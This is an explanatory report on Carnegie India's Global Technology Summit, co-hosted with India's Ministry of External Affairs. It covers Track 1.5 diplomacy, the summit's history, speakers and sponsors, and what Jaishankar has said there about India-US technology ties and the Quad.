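# Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit and the Ministry of External Affairs

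## What is the Global Technology Summit, and what does "Track 1.5" mean?

The Global Technology Summit is a conference on technology and geopolitics that Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, holds with India's foreign ministry, the Ministry of External Affairs. Most of the summit consists of public talks by ministers, diplomats, executives and researchers, but smaller groups also meet in private. The tenth summit took place in New Delhi from 2 to 4 December 2026, under the theme *Pravaah*, Hindi for "flow".

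The ministry planned more than 25 public discussions and 10 closed-door sessions for the tenth edition, with over 350 speakers and participants (IANS, *India to host 10th edition of Global Technology Summit from Dec 2*, 2026). On the opening day, Rodríguez Delis reported that 24 countries were represented (*Expertos internacionales debaten sobre geotecnología en India*, 2026). S. Jaishankar, India's external affairs minister, gave a speech at the summit (Hindustan Times, *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships*, 2026).

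Carnegie India's event website, *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026), explains "flow" as the movement of technology, data and ideas across borders. It contrasts this with a period of "de-risking", in which governments and companies cut their dependence on suppliers they do not trust. The programme has four subject areas, also called "tracks". One covers the large-scale use of AI, and another covers strategic partnerships in technology. The other two deal with geopolitics and security, and with society and the governance of digital technology. These subject areas are unrelated to the numbered tracks of diplomacy.

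Carnegie India opened in 2016 as the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute in Washington that the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie founded in 1910. The Endowment runs centres in several countries and takes no institutional position on public policy. A recommendation in a summit report is therefore not the Endowment's official view, and it becomes the Indian government's view only if the government separately adopts it.

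### The three tracks

Diplomats and scholars sort talks between countries into numbered tracks, according to who takes part and on whose behalf. In Track 1 talks, ministers, ambassadors or civil servants speak for their governments, and what they agree can commit their states. One example is a meeting of foreign ministers from the Quad, a group of Australia, India, Japan and the United States that consults on the Indo-Pacific.

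Track 2 refers to talks among people outside government, such as academics, executives and retired officials. Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, brought the term into use in 1981 for unofficial contact between members of hostile groups or nations. Track 1.5, a later term, refers to talks in which serving officials meet non-officials, usually in private, without binding their governments.

The mixture of officials and non-officials is useful because officials cannot easily test ideas in a formal negotiation. Suppose a government wants to know whether a partner would accept inspections of imported equipment in return for faster export licences. If its negotiator raises the idea, the partner may treat it as an offer and quote it later, and ministers at home may ask who authorised it. At a Track 1.5 meeting, the same official can raise the idea as a question and hear immediately from the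 other side's officials and from a company that would face the inspections. If the idea is well received, the official writes it up for superiors, who may take it into Track 1. Otherwise, the official can drop it with little harm done.

At a Track 1.5 meeting, a firm or scholar who would otherwise send a written comment to one ministry can argue with officials of two governments in the same hour, before either has settled its policy. The division between officials and outsiders is also less sharp than the track numbers suggest. At the 2020 summit, Jaishankar shared the opening conversation with William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment. A month later, President-elect Joe Biden chose Burns to run the CIA.

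Nobody at a Track 1.5 meeting has authority to agree to anything, so the best available result is an idea that somebody else adopts afterwards. Because participants leave little on paper, a parliament or a historian will struggle to show that a later decision began there. Officials may also just repeat their government's position, since their counterparts know whom they work for. The host chooses which outsiders to invite, so the outsiders who get heard are people the host already knows or wants to know.

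Many such meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute of international affairs that first wrote it down in 1927. Participants may use what they hear, but they may not reveal who said it, which organisation the speaker came from or who else attended. This is less strict than "off the record" in the usual journalistic sense, which bars the listener from publishing the remarks at all.

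Carnegie India's practice is closer to the Chatham House Rule than the term "off-the-record" implies. Its *Report 2025* (2025), on the ninth summit, refers to "off-the-record, closed-door discussions" but summarizes every one of them without naming the speakers.

### How far the term fits the summit

Most of the summit is public, so it is not Track 1.5 in the strict sense. A minister who speaks on stage and on camera is on the record, and other governments will remember what was said. At the ninth summit, in April 2025, Carnegie India counted 2,002 in-person attendees and just over 180 participants in the closed sessions. Fewer than three in ten of the sessions planned for 2026 were closed.

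Carnegie India lists eight closed-door discussions for 2025 and calls only two of them "Track 1.5". Both concerned India and the United States. One dealt with AI infrastructure, and the other with supply chains for active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that give medicines their effect. The other six discussions covered India's upcoming AI summit, digital public infrastructure (shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange), civil nuclear cooperation, cybersecurity, geopolitics and farm technology.

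The guest lists alone do not explain which events are labelled Track 1.5. The cybersecurity roundtable brought together cyber ambassadors, other government officials, industry leaders and think tank staff, which fits any ordinary definition of the term, yet Carnegie India calls it a roundtable. The likeliest explanation is that the organisers keep the term for talks between two specific countries on a programme that their governments have already started. The nuclear discussion is an awkward fit for this explanation because it also dealt with cooperation between India and the United States but was not given the label. The summary does not identify the kinds of people who took part in that discussion.

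Another meeting fit the definition of Track 1.5, although it was not called that. On 9 April 2025, the day before the summit, Carnegie India and the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank that works on transatlantic relations, held an invitation-only forum under the Chatham House Rule. The guests were senior officials and people from companies and think tanks in India, Europe and the United States. The published account names one speaker, India's foreign secretary Vikram Misri, and reports his remarks at length, presumably with the ministry's agreement.

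In a looser sense, the whole summit is Track 1.5, because a ministry and a private institute host it together, officials share panels with executives and academics, and no session can produce an agreement between states. This use of the term is reasonable as long as readers don't take it to mean that the whole summit is a confidential dialogue. Closed dialogues are useful because officials can suggest an idea and later back away from it, which they can't do on a panel in front of an audience.

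### Ten editions in eleven years

The table also includes the Innovation Dialogue, a smaller and more technical meeting that Carnegie India added to the series in 2024.

| Edition | Dates | Place | Theme or focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6–7 December 2016 | Bengaluru | The Future of India's Digital Economy |
| 2nd | 7–8 December 2017 | Bengaluru | The Road Ahead: Navigating Technology and Diplomacy |
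| 3rd | 17–19 December 2018 | Bengaluru | Technology and Society: Getting the Balance Right |
| 4th | 4–6 December 2019 | Bengaluru | The Future of Data |
| 5th | 14–18 December 2020 | Online | Geopolitics of Technology |
| 6th | 14–16 December 2021 | New Delhi | Global Meets Local |
| 7th | 29 November–1 December 2022 | New Delhi and online | Geopolitics of Technology |
| 8th | 4–6 December 2023 | New Delhi | Geopolitics of Technology |
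| Innovation Dialogue | 8–9 October 2024 | Bengaluru | AI, digital public infrastructure, technology partnerships |
| 9th | 10–12 April 2025 | New Delhi | *Sambhavna* ("possibilities") |
| Innovation Dialogue | 11 December 2025 | New Delhi | AI's practical impact |
| 10th | 2–4 December 2026 | New Delhi | *Pravaah* ("flow") |

The first four editions met in Bengaluru, the centre of India's software industry, and much of their agenda was domestic. The programme in Carnegie India's *2018 Global Technology Summit* (2018) has sessions on digital payments, gene editing, cancer treatment and 5G for villages, and gives forty minutes to "Technology and Diplomacy". The next year's subject was how to let data cross borders without giving up privacy. Carnegie India's *2019 Global Technology Summit* (2019) also records a workshop where start-ups and venture capitalists could describe their difficulty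 in balancing innovation with data privacy.

The organisers moved the fifth summit online because of the pandemic and extended it to five days, each with its own sub-theme. They titled it "Geopolitics of Technology" and used that title again in 2022 and 2023. When they returned to a physical venue in 2021, they chose the capital, and the main summit has stayed there. The location and the titles thus both shifted towards government and foreign policy, though not consistently. Diplomacy was already in the 2017 title, and the 2021 theme had little to do with rivalry between states.

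Attendance in 2022 was hybrid, as the Embassy of India, Lima, announced in *Global Technology Summit 2022* (2022). The Datasphere Initiative's *Global Technology Summit 2022* (2022), a rare outside reference to the private sessions, mentions that one of the organisation's directors was invited to a closed-door discussion on privacy in digital architectures. The closed sessions in 2025 continued a practice that goes back at least to the online edition of 2020, where they ran beside the public panels.

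No full summit took place in 2024, and sixteen months passed between the eighth and ninth editions. In between, Carnegie India held the first Innovation Dialogue, which, unlike the summit, was mostly closed to the public. More than 170 participants from nineteen countries spent most of two days in closed workshops and roundtables, with public sessions only at the end, according to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2024* (2024). The organisers chose Bengaluru to reach engineers and founders as well as policy staff.

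The second Dialogue dropped that feature. It took place over one day in New Delhi and was an official preliminary event for the AI Impact Summit, the international AI conference that India was to host in February 2026. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025* (2025) describes a programme built on examples of AI in farming, health care and education, and on the shortages of computing power and good data that hold such projects back. The tenth summit came another year later, twenty months after the ninth, though the organisers still call the event annual.

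### When the ministry became co-host

The ministry has backed the summit since 2016 and was publicly declared its co-host by December 2020. The evidence is mixed on whether it co-hosted the earlier editions. Carnegie India's 2026 event site dates the co-hosting to the summit's "inception in 2016", but its older notices do not call the ministry a co-host. Carnegie India's *2016 Global Technology Summit* (2016) describes the first edition as "supported by" the ministry. Carnegie India's *2017 Global Technology Summit* (2017) names only the think tank as having "convened" the second, and its texts on the 2018 and 2019 editions name no co-host.

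The ministry did take part in the summit in those years. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit 2017 Agenda* (2017) shows that Jaishankar, then foreign secretary, spoke in the first session alongside Japan's ambassador. A ministry secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, gave the keynote in 2018. Another gave it in 2019, when Jaishankar, by then the minister, sent a video message. A ministry can send speakers to a conference without running it, so these appearances do not settle whether it ran the summit.

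The wording changed in 2020. A sponsored article by BloombergQuint described the summit as "co-hosted this year by" the ministry, which could imply a new arrangement. Carnegie India's director, Rudra Chaudhuri, also called it co-hosted while moderating the opening conversation. But Jaishankar told the same audience that the ministry and Carnegie had been partners in the event "for some years now", according to the transcript in Jaishankar (2020), *EAM's remarks at the Global Technology Summit*. The High Commission of India, Kuala Lumpur, went further in *Global Technology Summit 2020*, listing the summit as one of the ministry's own four flagship annual conferences, with the Raisina Dialogue, the Geo-economic Dialogue and the Indian Ocean Conference.

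"Supported by" may also mean more than it appears to. Gateway House, the think tank behind the Geo-economic Dialogue, used both "co-hosted" and "supported by" to describe the ministry's part in a single conference in February 2017, two months after the first Global Technology Summit. If the ministry's partners treated the terms as interchangeable at the time, Carnegie India's later claim about 2016 could be accurate, and the 2020 change would be only in how the ministry's role was described.

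## What does the ministry do as co-host, and who takes part?

The ministry's most visible contribution to the summit is its speakers. S. Jaishankar, the external affairs minister, opens the public programme, and serving diplomats sit on panels with executives and academics. Carnegie India seems to handle most of the practical work. According to its web page *Global Technology Summit*, Carnegie India has stopped taking bids from contractors for production, technology and management services at the 2026 edition.

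In 2025 Jaishankar gave the inaugural address on the second day, because the organisers had filled the first with five closed sessions. He then took questions from Carnegie India's director, Rudra Chaudhuri. The organisers probably held the closed sessions first again in 2026, when the summit began on 2 December and Jaishankar gave the keynote on 3 December.

Foreign minister Jaishankar explained in 2026 why he does not leave a technology conference to MeitY, the electronics and IT ministry. Technology influences how states behave, he said, "and that's our business in MEA", according to Webindia123's *"Indian diplomacy important" in era of "pervasive tech"* (2026). Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026) reported that he also contrasted today's technology with the nuclear, space and defence programmes of earlier decades, which governments largely controlled. A foreign ministry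 needs somewhere to meet companies if they now own much of the technology that states bargain over.

The ministry also publicises the summit. Its statement of 1 December 2026 gave the theme, the expected numbers and some of the countries taking part. An IANS story drawing on the statement called the summit India's "flagship geo-technology dialogue", while Carnegie India calls the event its own flagship. The Indian Awaaz's *350 Experts from 20 Countries to Discuss Global Technology Rules* (2026) has the same figures, so the two reports count as one source.

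Co-hosting probably also helps to attract foreign officials. Ambassadors in New Delhi deal with the ministry every week, so they have good reason to accept its invitations. But some of the American and European guests in 2025 may have come for the German Marshall Fund's closed forum, which took place two days before the public sessions began, and stayed on.

### The technology division

The ministry's technology specialists work in its New, Emerging and Strategic Technologies division, known as NEST. The ministry created it in January 2020, while governments were arguing over whether to let the Chinese company Huawei build their 5G networks. NEST works out what new technologies mean for India's foreign policy, deals with other governments about them and helps prepare India's position for negotiations on rules for them at bodies such as the United Nations.

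Other parts of the government hold much of the power in this field. MeitY leads on domestic AI policy, and the Indian and US national security advisers led iCET, the two countries' 2023 technology initiative. The 2025 agenda reflected this. Mahaveer Singhvi, the joint secretary for NEST, spoke on a panel about AI and energy use, while Sushil Pal of MeitY was the only serving official on the panel about TRUST, the initiative that replaced iCET.

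Carnegie India's 2025 report mentions NEST only in Singhvi's job title, which is not enough to show that the division runs the summit for the ministry. The ministry was first publicly described as co-host in December 2020, NEST's first year, but that may be a coincidence.

### What the hosts have not explained

The 2025 report does not state whether the ministry contributed money. It also does not state who approves the agenda, who chooses the speakers or whether the ministry can turn down a guest.

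One 2025 panel provides a little indirect evidence about the ministry's control. The panel argued that India should overhaul its national AI mission, fund it adequately and remove bureaucratic obstacles. Carnegie India published this in a report that credits the ministry as co-host, so the ministry tolerates at least some criticism of the government. However, the AI mission belongs to a different ministry, MeitY, so a panel that attacked India's foreign policy would be a harder test.

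The ministry has a similar arrangement with another New Delhi think tank, the Observer Research Foundation. Together they hold the Raisina Dialogue, an annual conference on world politics that also began in 2016. It is much larger than the summit and attracts more senior guests. New Zealand's prime minister spoke at the opening of the March 2025 edition, for which the ministry expected more than 3,500 participants from about 125 countries. A month later, no minister from another country spoke in the public sessions of the Global Technology Summit. Its foreign guests were mostly ambassadors and specialists in subjects such as cybersecurity, space or digital identity.

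The ministry also collaborated on Technology Dialogue 2026, a conference in Bengaluru convened by the government's principal scientific adviser, according to IANS's *India advances global tech diplomacy, cooperation through Technology Dialogue 2026* (2026). The Observer Research Foundation and others were also collaborators. A government office led that conference, whereas the Global Technology Summit carries a think tank's name.

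### Officials on the public stage in 2025

The table shows the number of officials on Carnegie India's printed agenda for 2025. It includes everyone whose listed job was in a national government or an EU institution, with each person counted once.

| Government | Officials | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| India: Ministry of External Affairs | 5 | Foreign minister; senior officials for western Europe and for NEST; an adviser on development aid; ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament |
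| India: MeitY | 5 | The ministry's top civil servant and four other senior officials |
| India: other offices | 4 | Commerce minister; principal scientific adviser; national cybersecurity coordinator; a defence ministry official |
| Germany | 3 | Ambassador; state secretary for digital affairs; director for cyber policy |
| Australia | 2 | High commissioner; cyber ambassador |
| European Union | 2 | Ambassador; space envoy |
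| France, Netherlands, Sweden | 1 each | Digital ambassador; cyber ambassador; a senior director in the prime minister's office |
| Brazil, Dominican Republic, Nigeria, Uganda | 1 each | Officials for public administration, communications or identity registration |
| United States, Japan | 0 | None |

Twenty-eight officials spoke, half of them Indian. This count leaves out retired officials, UN staff, and three Indians from bodies close to the government, such as the investment agency Invest India. Although the Ministry of External Affairs is the co-host, it supplied no more speakers than MeitY did, and several Indian ministries shared the government's role on stage.

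European and Australian officials discussed geopolitics, AI, cybersecurity and space. The other four foreign officials, from Africa and Latin America, all spoke in sessions on digital public infrastructure, which India promotes abroad. The ministry's aid adviser joined three of them on one panel.

The main American speaker on technology ties with India was Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology and national security policy at the White House under President Biden but had left government by April 2025. The other Americans on stage came from think tanks, companies and a trade association. Yet Carnegie India reports that "officials from both countries" attended the closed session on AI infrastructure. It doesn't name the Americans or give their number or rank, and it is the only source for the claim.

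They may have been absent from the stage because Donald Trump's second administration was less than three months old and the United States had no ambassador in New Delhi. American officials may also have preferred a closed room because their policies on tariffs and chip exports were still changing. Neither explanation applies to Japan, whose ambassador had spoken in the first session of the 2017 summit.

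The summit mainly brings together India's existing partners and countries that might adopt Indian digital systems. Nobody on the 2025 agenda represented a Chinese or Russian institution, although several panels discussed both countries.

### How many people come

Carnegie India counted 98 speakers in 2025, which matches the number of people in the printed agenda if moderators are included. Over 6,400 people registered to attend in person or online, and Carnegie India calls the in-person turnout of about 2,000 a record for the summit.

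The organisers' online figures are less reliable. Carnegie India's report puts total video views at about 2.7 million and then gives a total viewership of over 8 million. It lists 1.55 million views for the news agency ANI, but elsewhere lists a combined total of only 592,043 for ANI and two other outlets.

The ministry expected over 350 "speakers and participants" in 2026. The nearest equivalent for 2025 is about 280 people, counting 98 speakers and 180 closed-door participants, if nobody was in both groups. The programme planned for 2026 was only slightly larger, with two more closed sessions than in 2025 and about as many public ones. The 2025 agenda lists 26 public sessions, not counting welcoming and closing remarks.

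The ministry named Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States among the countries sending participants in 2026, and the Indian Awaaz also listed Brazil. These lists don't separate officials from executives and scholars, so they don't show whether American or Japanese officials took part in the public sessions again.

Apart from Jaishankar, the people reporters quoted on 3 December came from outside national governments. IANS's *India has done remarkable job in building digital, local capacities* (2026) includes comments from the research firm Rhodium Group, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and a Brazilian technology institute. A panel on digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on, consisted of people from Anthropic, IBM India, Mozilla, Nxtra (the data-centre business of the Indian telecoms group Airtel) and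 a German think tank that studies China, according to Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate* (2026).

Students also attend, through the Young Ambassadors Program. In 2025, the program gave them access to closed-door discussions as well as public ones.

### Partners, sponsors and influence

The 2025 summit had eleven "summit partners": Amazon, Google, IBM, LinkedIn, Mastercard, Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Salesforce, SAP and Tata Consultancy Services. Tata Trusts, the largest shareholder in the company that controls Tata Consultancy Services, was the "philanthropy partner". Carnegie India says these organisations gave "support" but does not publish the amounts.

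The summit also had nine "knowledge partners", including the Gates Foundation, the German Marshall Fund, Co-Develop and the EkStep Foundation. Co-Develop funds digital public infrastructure and EkStep builds it, and their chief executives moderated two of the panels on that subject.

All the summit partners except Qualcomm had speakers on the public stage. These 16 people made up about one in six of everyone named on the agenda. The panel on "The Promise of Artificial Intelligence" had seven speakers. Two were Indian and German officials, four came from Salesforce, Microsoft, LinkedIn and Tata Consultancy Services, and the seventh was a volunteer at EkStep. None of them was an independent researcher or critic of the industry, though a Carnegie India fellow moderated.

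Infosys and the drug maker Biocon, both Indian, had speakers without being partners, so sponsorship was not a condition of speaking. But every large foreign technology company that spoke was a summit partner. This doesn't prove that the companies bought their places. A company interested enough in India to send an executive may also be willing to sponsor a conference there, and any organiser of an AI summit would want Google and Microsoft to attend.

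Critics of think tanks worry about this kind of closeness. In *How Think Tanks Amplify Corporate America's Influence* (2016), the New York Times reporters Eric Lipton and Brooke Williams used internal documents to describe how American think tanks had promoted donors' interests while presenting their work as independent. One example was the Brookings Institution's work with Lennar, a home builder and Brookings donor that wanted support for a redevelopment project in San Francisco. Brookings denied that donors had compromised its research. The investigation did not examine this summit, but any think tank that depends on companies with a stake in the policies it discusses has the same incentive.

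To address concerns about donor influence, the Carnegie Endowment publishes its donors' names, grouped by gift size, and has a policy that its scholars control their own conclusions. This is a reasonable safeguard for research papers, where readers can check the argument. It does less for a conference, because a sponsor can benefit without influencing what Carnegie India writes. According to the 2026 event website, business visitors can ["build partnerships with policymakers"]. A company that wants a licence, a contract or a lighter rule may gain more from meeting the right official than from a favourable report.

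Companies also use the public stage to argue for policies that suit them. On the 2026 sovereignty panel, IBM's representative said that a country may not need to own every layer of its technology, and Nxtra's chief executive said that India should stay open to foreign technology. Mozilla, which makes open-source software, argued for open systems. Anthropic's Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former president of the Carnegie Endowment, said that democracies should stay at the frontier of AI even if this sometimes requires export controls. These arguments may all be sound, and listeners who know who employs the speakers can allow for their interests.

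After the closed 2025 discussion on AI infrastructure, Carnegie India reported "strong support" for promoting American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and for keeping them free of export controls. Meta, a summit partner, makes one such model, Llama. People with no obvious stake in Meta also backed the idea. Chhabra, the former White House official, called models like Llama a viable alternative to China's DeepSeek. But Carnegie India's summary does not identify the participants, so readers cannot tell whether Meta took part or who first proposed the recommendation.

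## What has India said there about technology ties with the United States and the Quad?

Since at least 2020, S. Jaishankar has described technology at the summit as central to India's relationship with the United States, though he has rarely gone into detail. The two governments announced their joint technology programmes elsewhere. Jaishankar's clearest recorded statement at the summit about the Quad dates from 2021.

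### From iCET to Pax Silica

President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) in May 2022, while they were in Tokyo for a Quad summit (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). The two countries' national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, held its first meeting in Washington on 31 January 2023. SA Perspectives (2023) gives the same two dates. The White House's *The United States and India Committed to Strengthening Strategic Technology Partnership* (2025) mixes up the two events, stating that Sullivan and Doval launched iCET in 2022.

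The aim was to bring the two countries' governments, companies and universities closer together on technologies that matter for both security and trade. The White House's *United States and India Elevate Strategic Partnership* (2023) gives the fullest list of projects, which covers research on AI and quantum technology, defence production, computer chips, space and telecoms. The two sides aimed to work on chip packaging and older types of chip, not the most advanced ones. The United States promised to quickly review General Electric's application to make jet engines jointly with India. The two countries also planned to train an Indian astronaut at NASA and to promote Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks that lets operators mix equipment from different suppliers.

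Much of iCET was about removing obstacles. The Biden administration promised to work with Congress to make it easier to export supercomputing technology and source code to India, and the two sides set up a standing mechanism to deal with regulatory barriers. By June 2024 the advisers had also promised to stop sensitive technology from leaking to "countries of concern", according to the White House's *The United States and India Continue to Chart an Ambitious Course* (2024). American officials use that phrase mainly for China.

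The foreign ministry had a small part in the first meeting. The ambassador to Washington was the only Indian diplomat on the White House's list of participants. The other Indian participants came from the space agency, defence research, telecoms, MeitY, the principal scientific adviser's office and the National Security Council Secretariat.

TRUST replaced iCET when Modi visited President Donald Trump on 13 February 2025. The two leaders also launched COMPACT, a wider initiative on defence, trade and technology, according to the joint statement on PMIndia (2025), the prime minister's website. The Wire's *What Key Issues Are Dropped From India-US Joint Statement* noted that the statement did not mention iCET and that TRUST looked very similar to it. The new administration may simply have wanted a new name for the initiative.

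ThePrint's *India, US unveil key technology and space initiatives in Modi-Trump meet* reported that TRUST's stated aim is to get governments, universities and companies working together on critical and emerging technologies. Modi listed AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and biotechnology as fields for cooperation, all of which iCET also covered. TRUST differs from iCET in its emphasis on supply chains for critical minerals, advanced materials and medicines, according to the South Asian Herald (2025). The two governments also announced a roadmap for AI infrastructure, meaning data centres and the chips and power they need.

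Pax Silica goes further in the same direction, but as a coalition rather than a bilateral programme. The United States launched it in December 2025 without India, which joined on 20 February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Its members want secure supply chains, from mineral processing and chip factories to data centres and advanced AI systems, according to Free Press Journal's *US Under Secretary Jacob Helberg To Visit India December 5-7* (2026). They also want to depend less on supply chains that a few producers dominate. India could negotiate each iCET project with one partner, whereas in Pax Silica it signed a declaration that other countries had already signed.

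### What Jaishankar said before and during iCET

At the summit's online edition in December 2020, Jaishankar called technology a "centerpiece" of the India–US relationship and said that trade, the Indian diaspora and strategic cooperation all depended on it. Biden had won the US election but had not taken office, and the two countries had no technology framework to discuss.

Rudra Chaudhuri of Carnegie India then asked how like-minded countries could build trust when they disagreed about the treatment of data. Jaishankar answered that trust was not a problem between India and the United States. He added that the two countries had recently made agreements so complex that they would not have considered them earlier. He probably had in mind an October 2020 defence agreement on sharing maps and satellite data. He did not address the disagreement over data, which was the harder part of the question.

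Jaishankar was more direct about self-reliance, the Indian government's policy of building up domestic industry, which critics abroad saw as protectionism. He read out a passage from an interview in which Biden had promised to invest in America first and to sign no new trade deals until that was done. He argued that India was entitled to the same ambition. The Jaishankar transcript shows that William Burns, his American partner in the conversation, largely agreed with him, saying that both countries had to balance self-reliance with openness.

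By the 2022 summit, Biden and Modi had announced iCET, but their advisers had not yet held its first meeting. Jaishankar spoke on 29 November, two days before India took over the G20 presidency. He said India had to stop thinking of technology as neutral and should give it real weight when choosing its partners, according to a PTI news agency report in Swarajya, *Technology No Longer Agnostic, Has Strong Political Connotation* (2022).

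PTI's report does not mention iCET, the United States or the Quad. Jaishankar said India's rise depended on chips, 5G, AI and space, which were all on the iCET list nine weeks later. This is weak evidence that he was signalling iCET, because almost any government would have named the same fields that year.

His remarks about data are more revealing. He said Indians had "woken up" in the previous two years to the question of where their data was stored, who processed it and what they did with it. This applied most obviously to China, whose apps India had begun banning in 2020. American companies also had reason to pay attention, because they process a great deal of Indian data and the Indian government had published a draft data protection bill less than two weeks earlier.

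On 4 December 2023, the summit's opening day, Jon Finer, the US principal deputy national security adviser, led a delegation to New Delhi to review iCET with Vikram Misri, then India's deputy national security adviser. Finer also met Jaishankar and Doval, according to the White House's *Readout of Principal Deputy National Security Advisor Jon Finer's Travel to India* (2023). He gave a keynote at the summit during the trip.

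Finer called iCET "the engine that is propelling our partnership into the future". He also said that India and the United States had removed many of the barriers to working together on chips, AI, quantum computing and space. His example of a joint project was NISAR, a $1.5 billion satellite that maps the Earth's surface every 12 days. He expected it to launch in early 2024, but it launched in July 2025. This account of his remarks comes from SPAN (2024), a US Embassy magazine, which had good reason to present the visit favorably.

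The visit came just after American prosecutors accused an Indian official of directing a plot to kill Gurpatwant Singh Pannun, a Sikh separatist, in New York. India's foreign ministry did not mention any discussion of the plot in its account of the review, as Dikshit reported in The Tribune. SPAN's article on the summit does not mention it either. Both governments evidently wanted the public to see the technology partnership as separate from the dispute, and a friendly conference suited that purpose.

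Jaishankar's 2023 speech dealt with digital infrastructure and the need to regulate technologies that have harmful effects, according to ThePrint. ThePrint also reported that the ministry's Policy Planning and Research Division co-hosted the summit that year, which makes it less likely that NEST, the ministry's technology division, was running the event.

Jaishankar had been much more specific about the United States at an Indian semiconductor conference four months before his summit address. *Remarks by EAM, Dr. S. Jaishankar at the SemiconIndia Conference 2023* (Jaishankar, 2023) is about India's role in critical and emerging technologies. Greater Kashmir reported that he went through joint work on telecoms, space, quantum research and defence start-ups. The speech was more informative about the state of India–US technology cooperation in 2023 than the coverage of his summit address.

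### April 2025: technology and tariffs

Jaishankar spoke at the ninth summit on 11 April 2025, two months after the launch of TRUST. Two days earlier, Trump had paused his newly announced higher tariffs on dozens of countries, including India, for 90 days. The US AI diffusion rule was due to limit India's purchases of advanced AI chips starting in May.

The minister told the summit that the United States had fundamentally changed how it dealt with the world, according to Carnegie India (2025). He said technology was now central to Trump's "Make America Great Again" programme, unlike in Trump's first term. He considered China's technological progress just as important, though less dramatic, and thought Europe's position had weakened. Punjab Kesari's *External Affairs Minister Talks Trade and Tech at Carnegie Summit* also reports that he called for trusted digital practices.

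In the conversation that followed, Jaishankar said that India had more to gain from its trade negotiations with the United States, the European Union and Britain than from partnerships with countries to its east. He acknowledged that India needed to amend its nuclear liability law to reassure foreign companies. He warned that technology choices last a long time, so India should choose its partners carefully and weigh its sovereignty against its strategic needs.

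Together, these remarks showed that India wanted a trade deal with Washington and was willing to change a law that had long deterred American reactor builders, but only if it stayed free to work with others. Piyush Goyal, the commerce minister, whose ministry was negotiating the deal, was also on the summit's programme. He said publicly that week that India would not rush into an agreement to meet a deadline if its national interest was at stake.

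Carnegie India's summary of the next panel, on technology partnerships, reports "broad consensus" that India–US technology ties were strong. India would bring resources and scale, and the United States technology and capital. The panel also discussed how a more transactional American approach could push India to meet higher expectations.

The summary attributes that approach to "a potential new Trump administration", although Trump had already been president for almost three months. Elsewhere, the report lists its recommendations on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek under the cybersecurity heading, and some of its cybersecurity recommendations under DeepSeek. The account of Jaishankar's speech may still be accurate, but these mistakes are a reason not to rely on its exact wording.

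### December 2026: "unstable equilibrium"

The tenth summit was the first since India joined Pax Silica. On 3 December 2026, Jaishankar said the world was in an "unstable equilibrium". He called it unstable because technology changes so quickly, and an equilibrium because the world would settle into that state by default.

According to Open Magazine, he argued that technology now spreads too fast and too unevenly for any country to shape the international order as tightly as before. He said there had been no "Alamogordo moment" and no "Sputnik moment", referring to the first nuclear test, in New Mexico in 1945, and the first satellite, launched by the Soviet Union in 1957. In both cases one government made a breakthrough and others had to catch up. Today companies sell new technology widely, and open-source developers give it away.

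Jaishankar's example was the use of AI by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. Open Magazine presented this as a case of a weaker group using innovation to make up for its lack of resources. Kumar (2026), writing for the Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran, presented it as a warning about technology falling into the wrong hands. The two readings are compatible, but the first is a reason for countries like India to innovate, while the second is a reason to restrict who gets the technology.

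He also cited the wars in Ukraine, the Gulf and the Red Sea, where each new military capability had quickly produced a response. He advised governments to work out which technologies add most to their national power. He said India needed stronger capabilities of its own, reliable supply chains and partners it could trust.

This argument only partly fits Pax Silica. The coalition's members assume that friendly governments can organize the supply of chips and minerals among themselves, which seems doubtful if technology spreads beyond anyone's control. The two positions can be reconciled, because anyone can copy software and open AI models, but only a few places can make advanced chips or refine certain minerals. India would then have to accept that its partners keep considerable control over the chips and minerals AI needs, which is the kind of dependence Jaishankar wants India to reduce.

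He had made much the same argument three weeks earlier at a Hindustan Times conference, where he said India would have to rebuild relationships, diversify and "de-risk". The title of the newspaper's report, *Emerging world order will be multipolar, transactional, unstable* (2026), summed up his forecast. His summit speech applied the same worldview to technology.

### How much the summit has to do with the Quad

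There is little evidence that the Quad features prominently at the summit, even though India's foreign ministry co-hosts it, the Quad's governments work together on technology, and iCET began on the sidelines of a Quad meeting.

The strongest evidence is an exchange from December 2021, when C. Raja Mohan, an Indian foreign-policy scholar, asked Jaishankar whether the Quad was real or only an aspiration. Jaishankar replied that it was "very much for real", as Prothom Alo's *Quad is very much for real* (2021) reported. He attributed this to its loose structure, which he said was new for all four countries, and its practical subjects, such as vaccines, student mobility and start-ups.

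In the same conversation he was sceptical about "decoupling", the idea of cutting economic ties with China. He called it fashionable and much easier to talk about than to do. He expected countries to hedge instead, with shorter and more numerous supply chains. This public statement from India's foreign minister was a useful clarification for the Quad, which an observer in 2021 could have seen as the start of an economic bloc against China.

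The Quad had launched a semiconductor supply chain initiative that September. A year later, Carnegie India included it in the draft agenda for the 2022 summit, in the notes for a closed discussion on chips. The organisers wanted participants to consider whether new chip policies in India, Japan and the United States fitted the initiative. This was a sensible subject for a private meeting, because each government was subsidising its own chip industry and they could easily have ended up competing for the same factories. But it was one of three questions for one session, and the Quad did not appear in any session title that year.

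The 2025 agenda had no Quad session either, and Carnegie India's report on that edition mentions the Quad only briefly. The agenda did include a conversation on cooperation with the European Union, "Tech Bridges: India-EU Tech Cooperation" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). No American or Japanese official appeared on the public stage, so the organisers could not have assembled a panel of serving officials from all four Quad governments.

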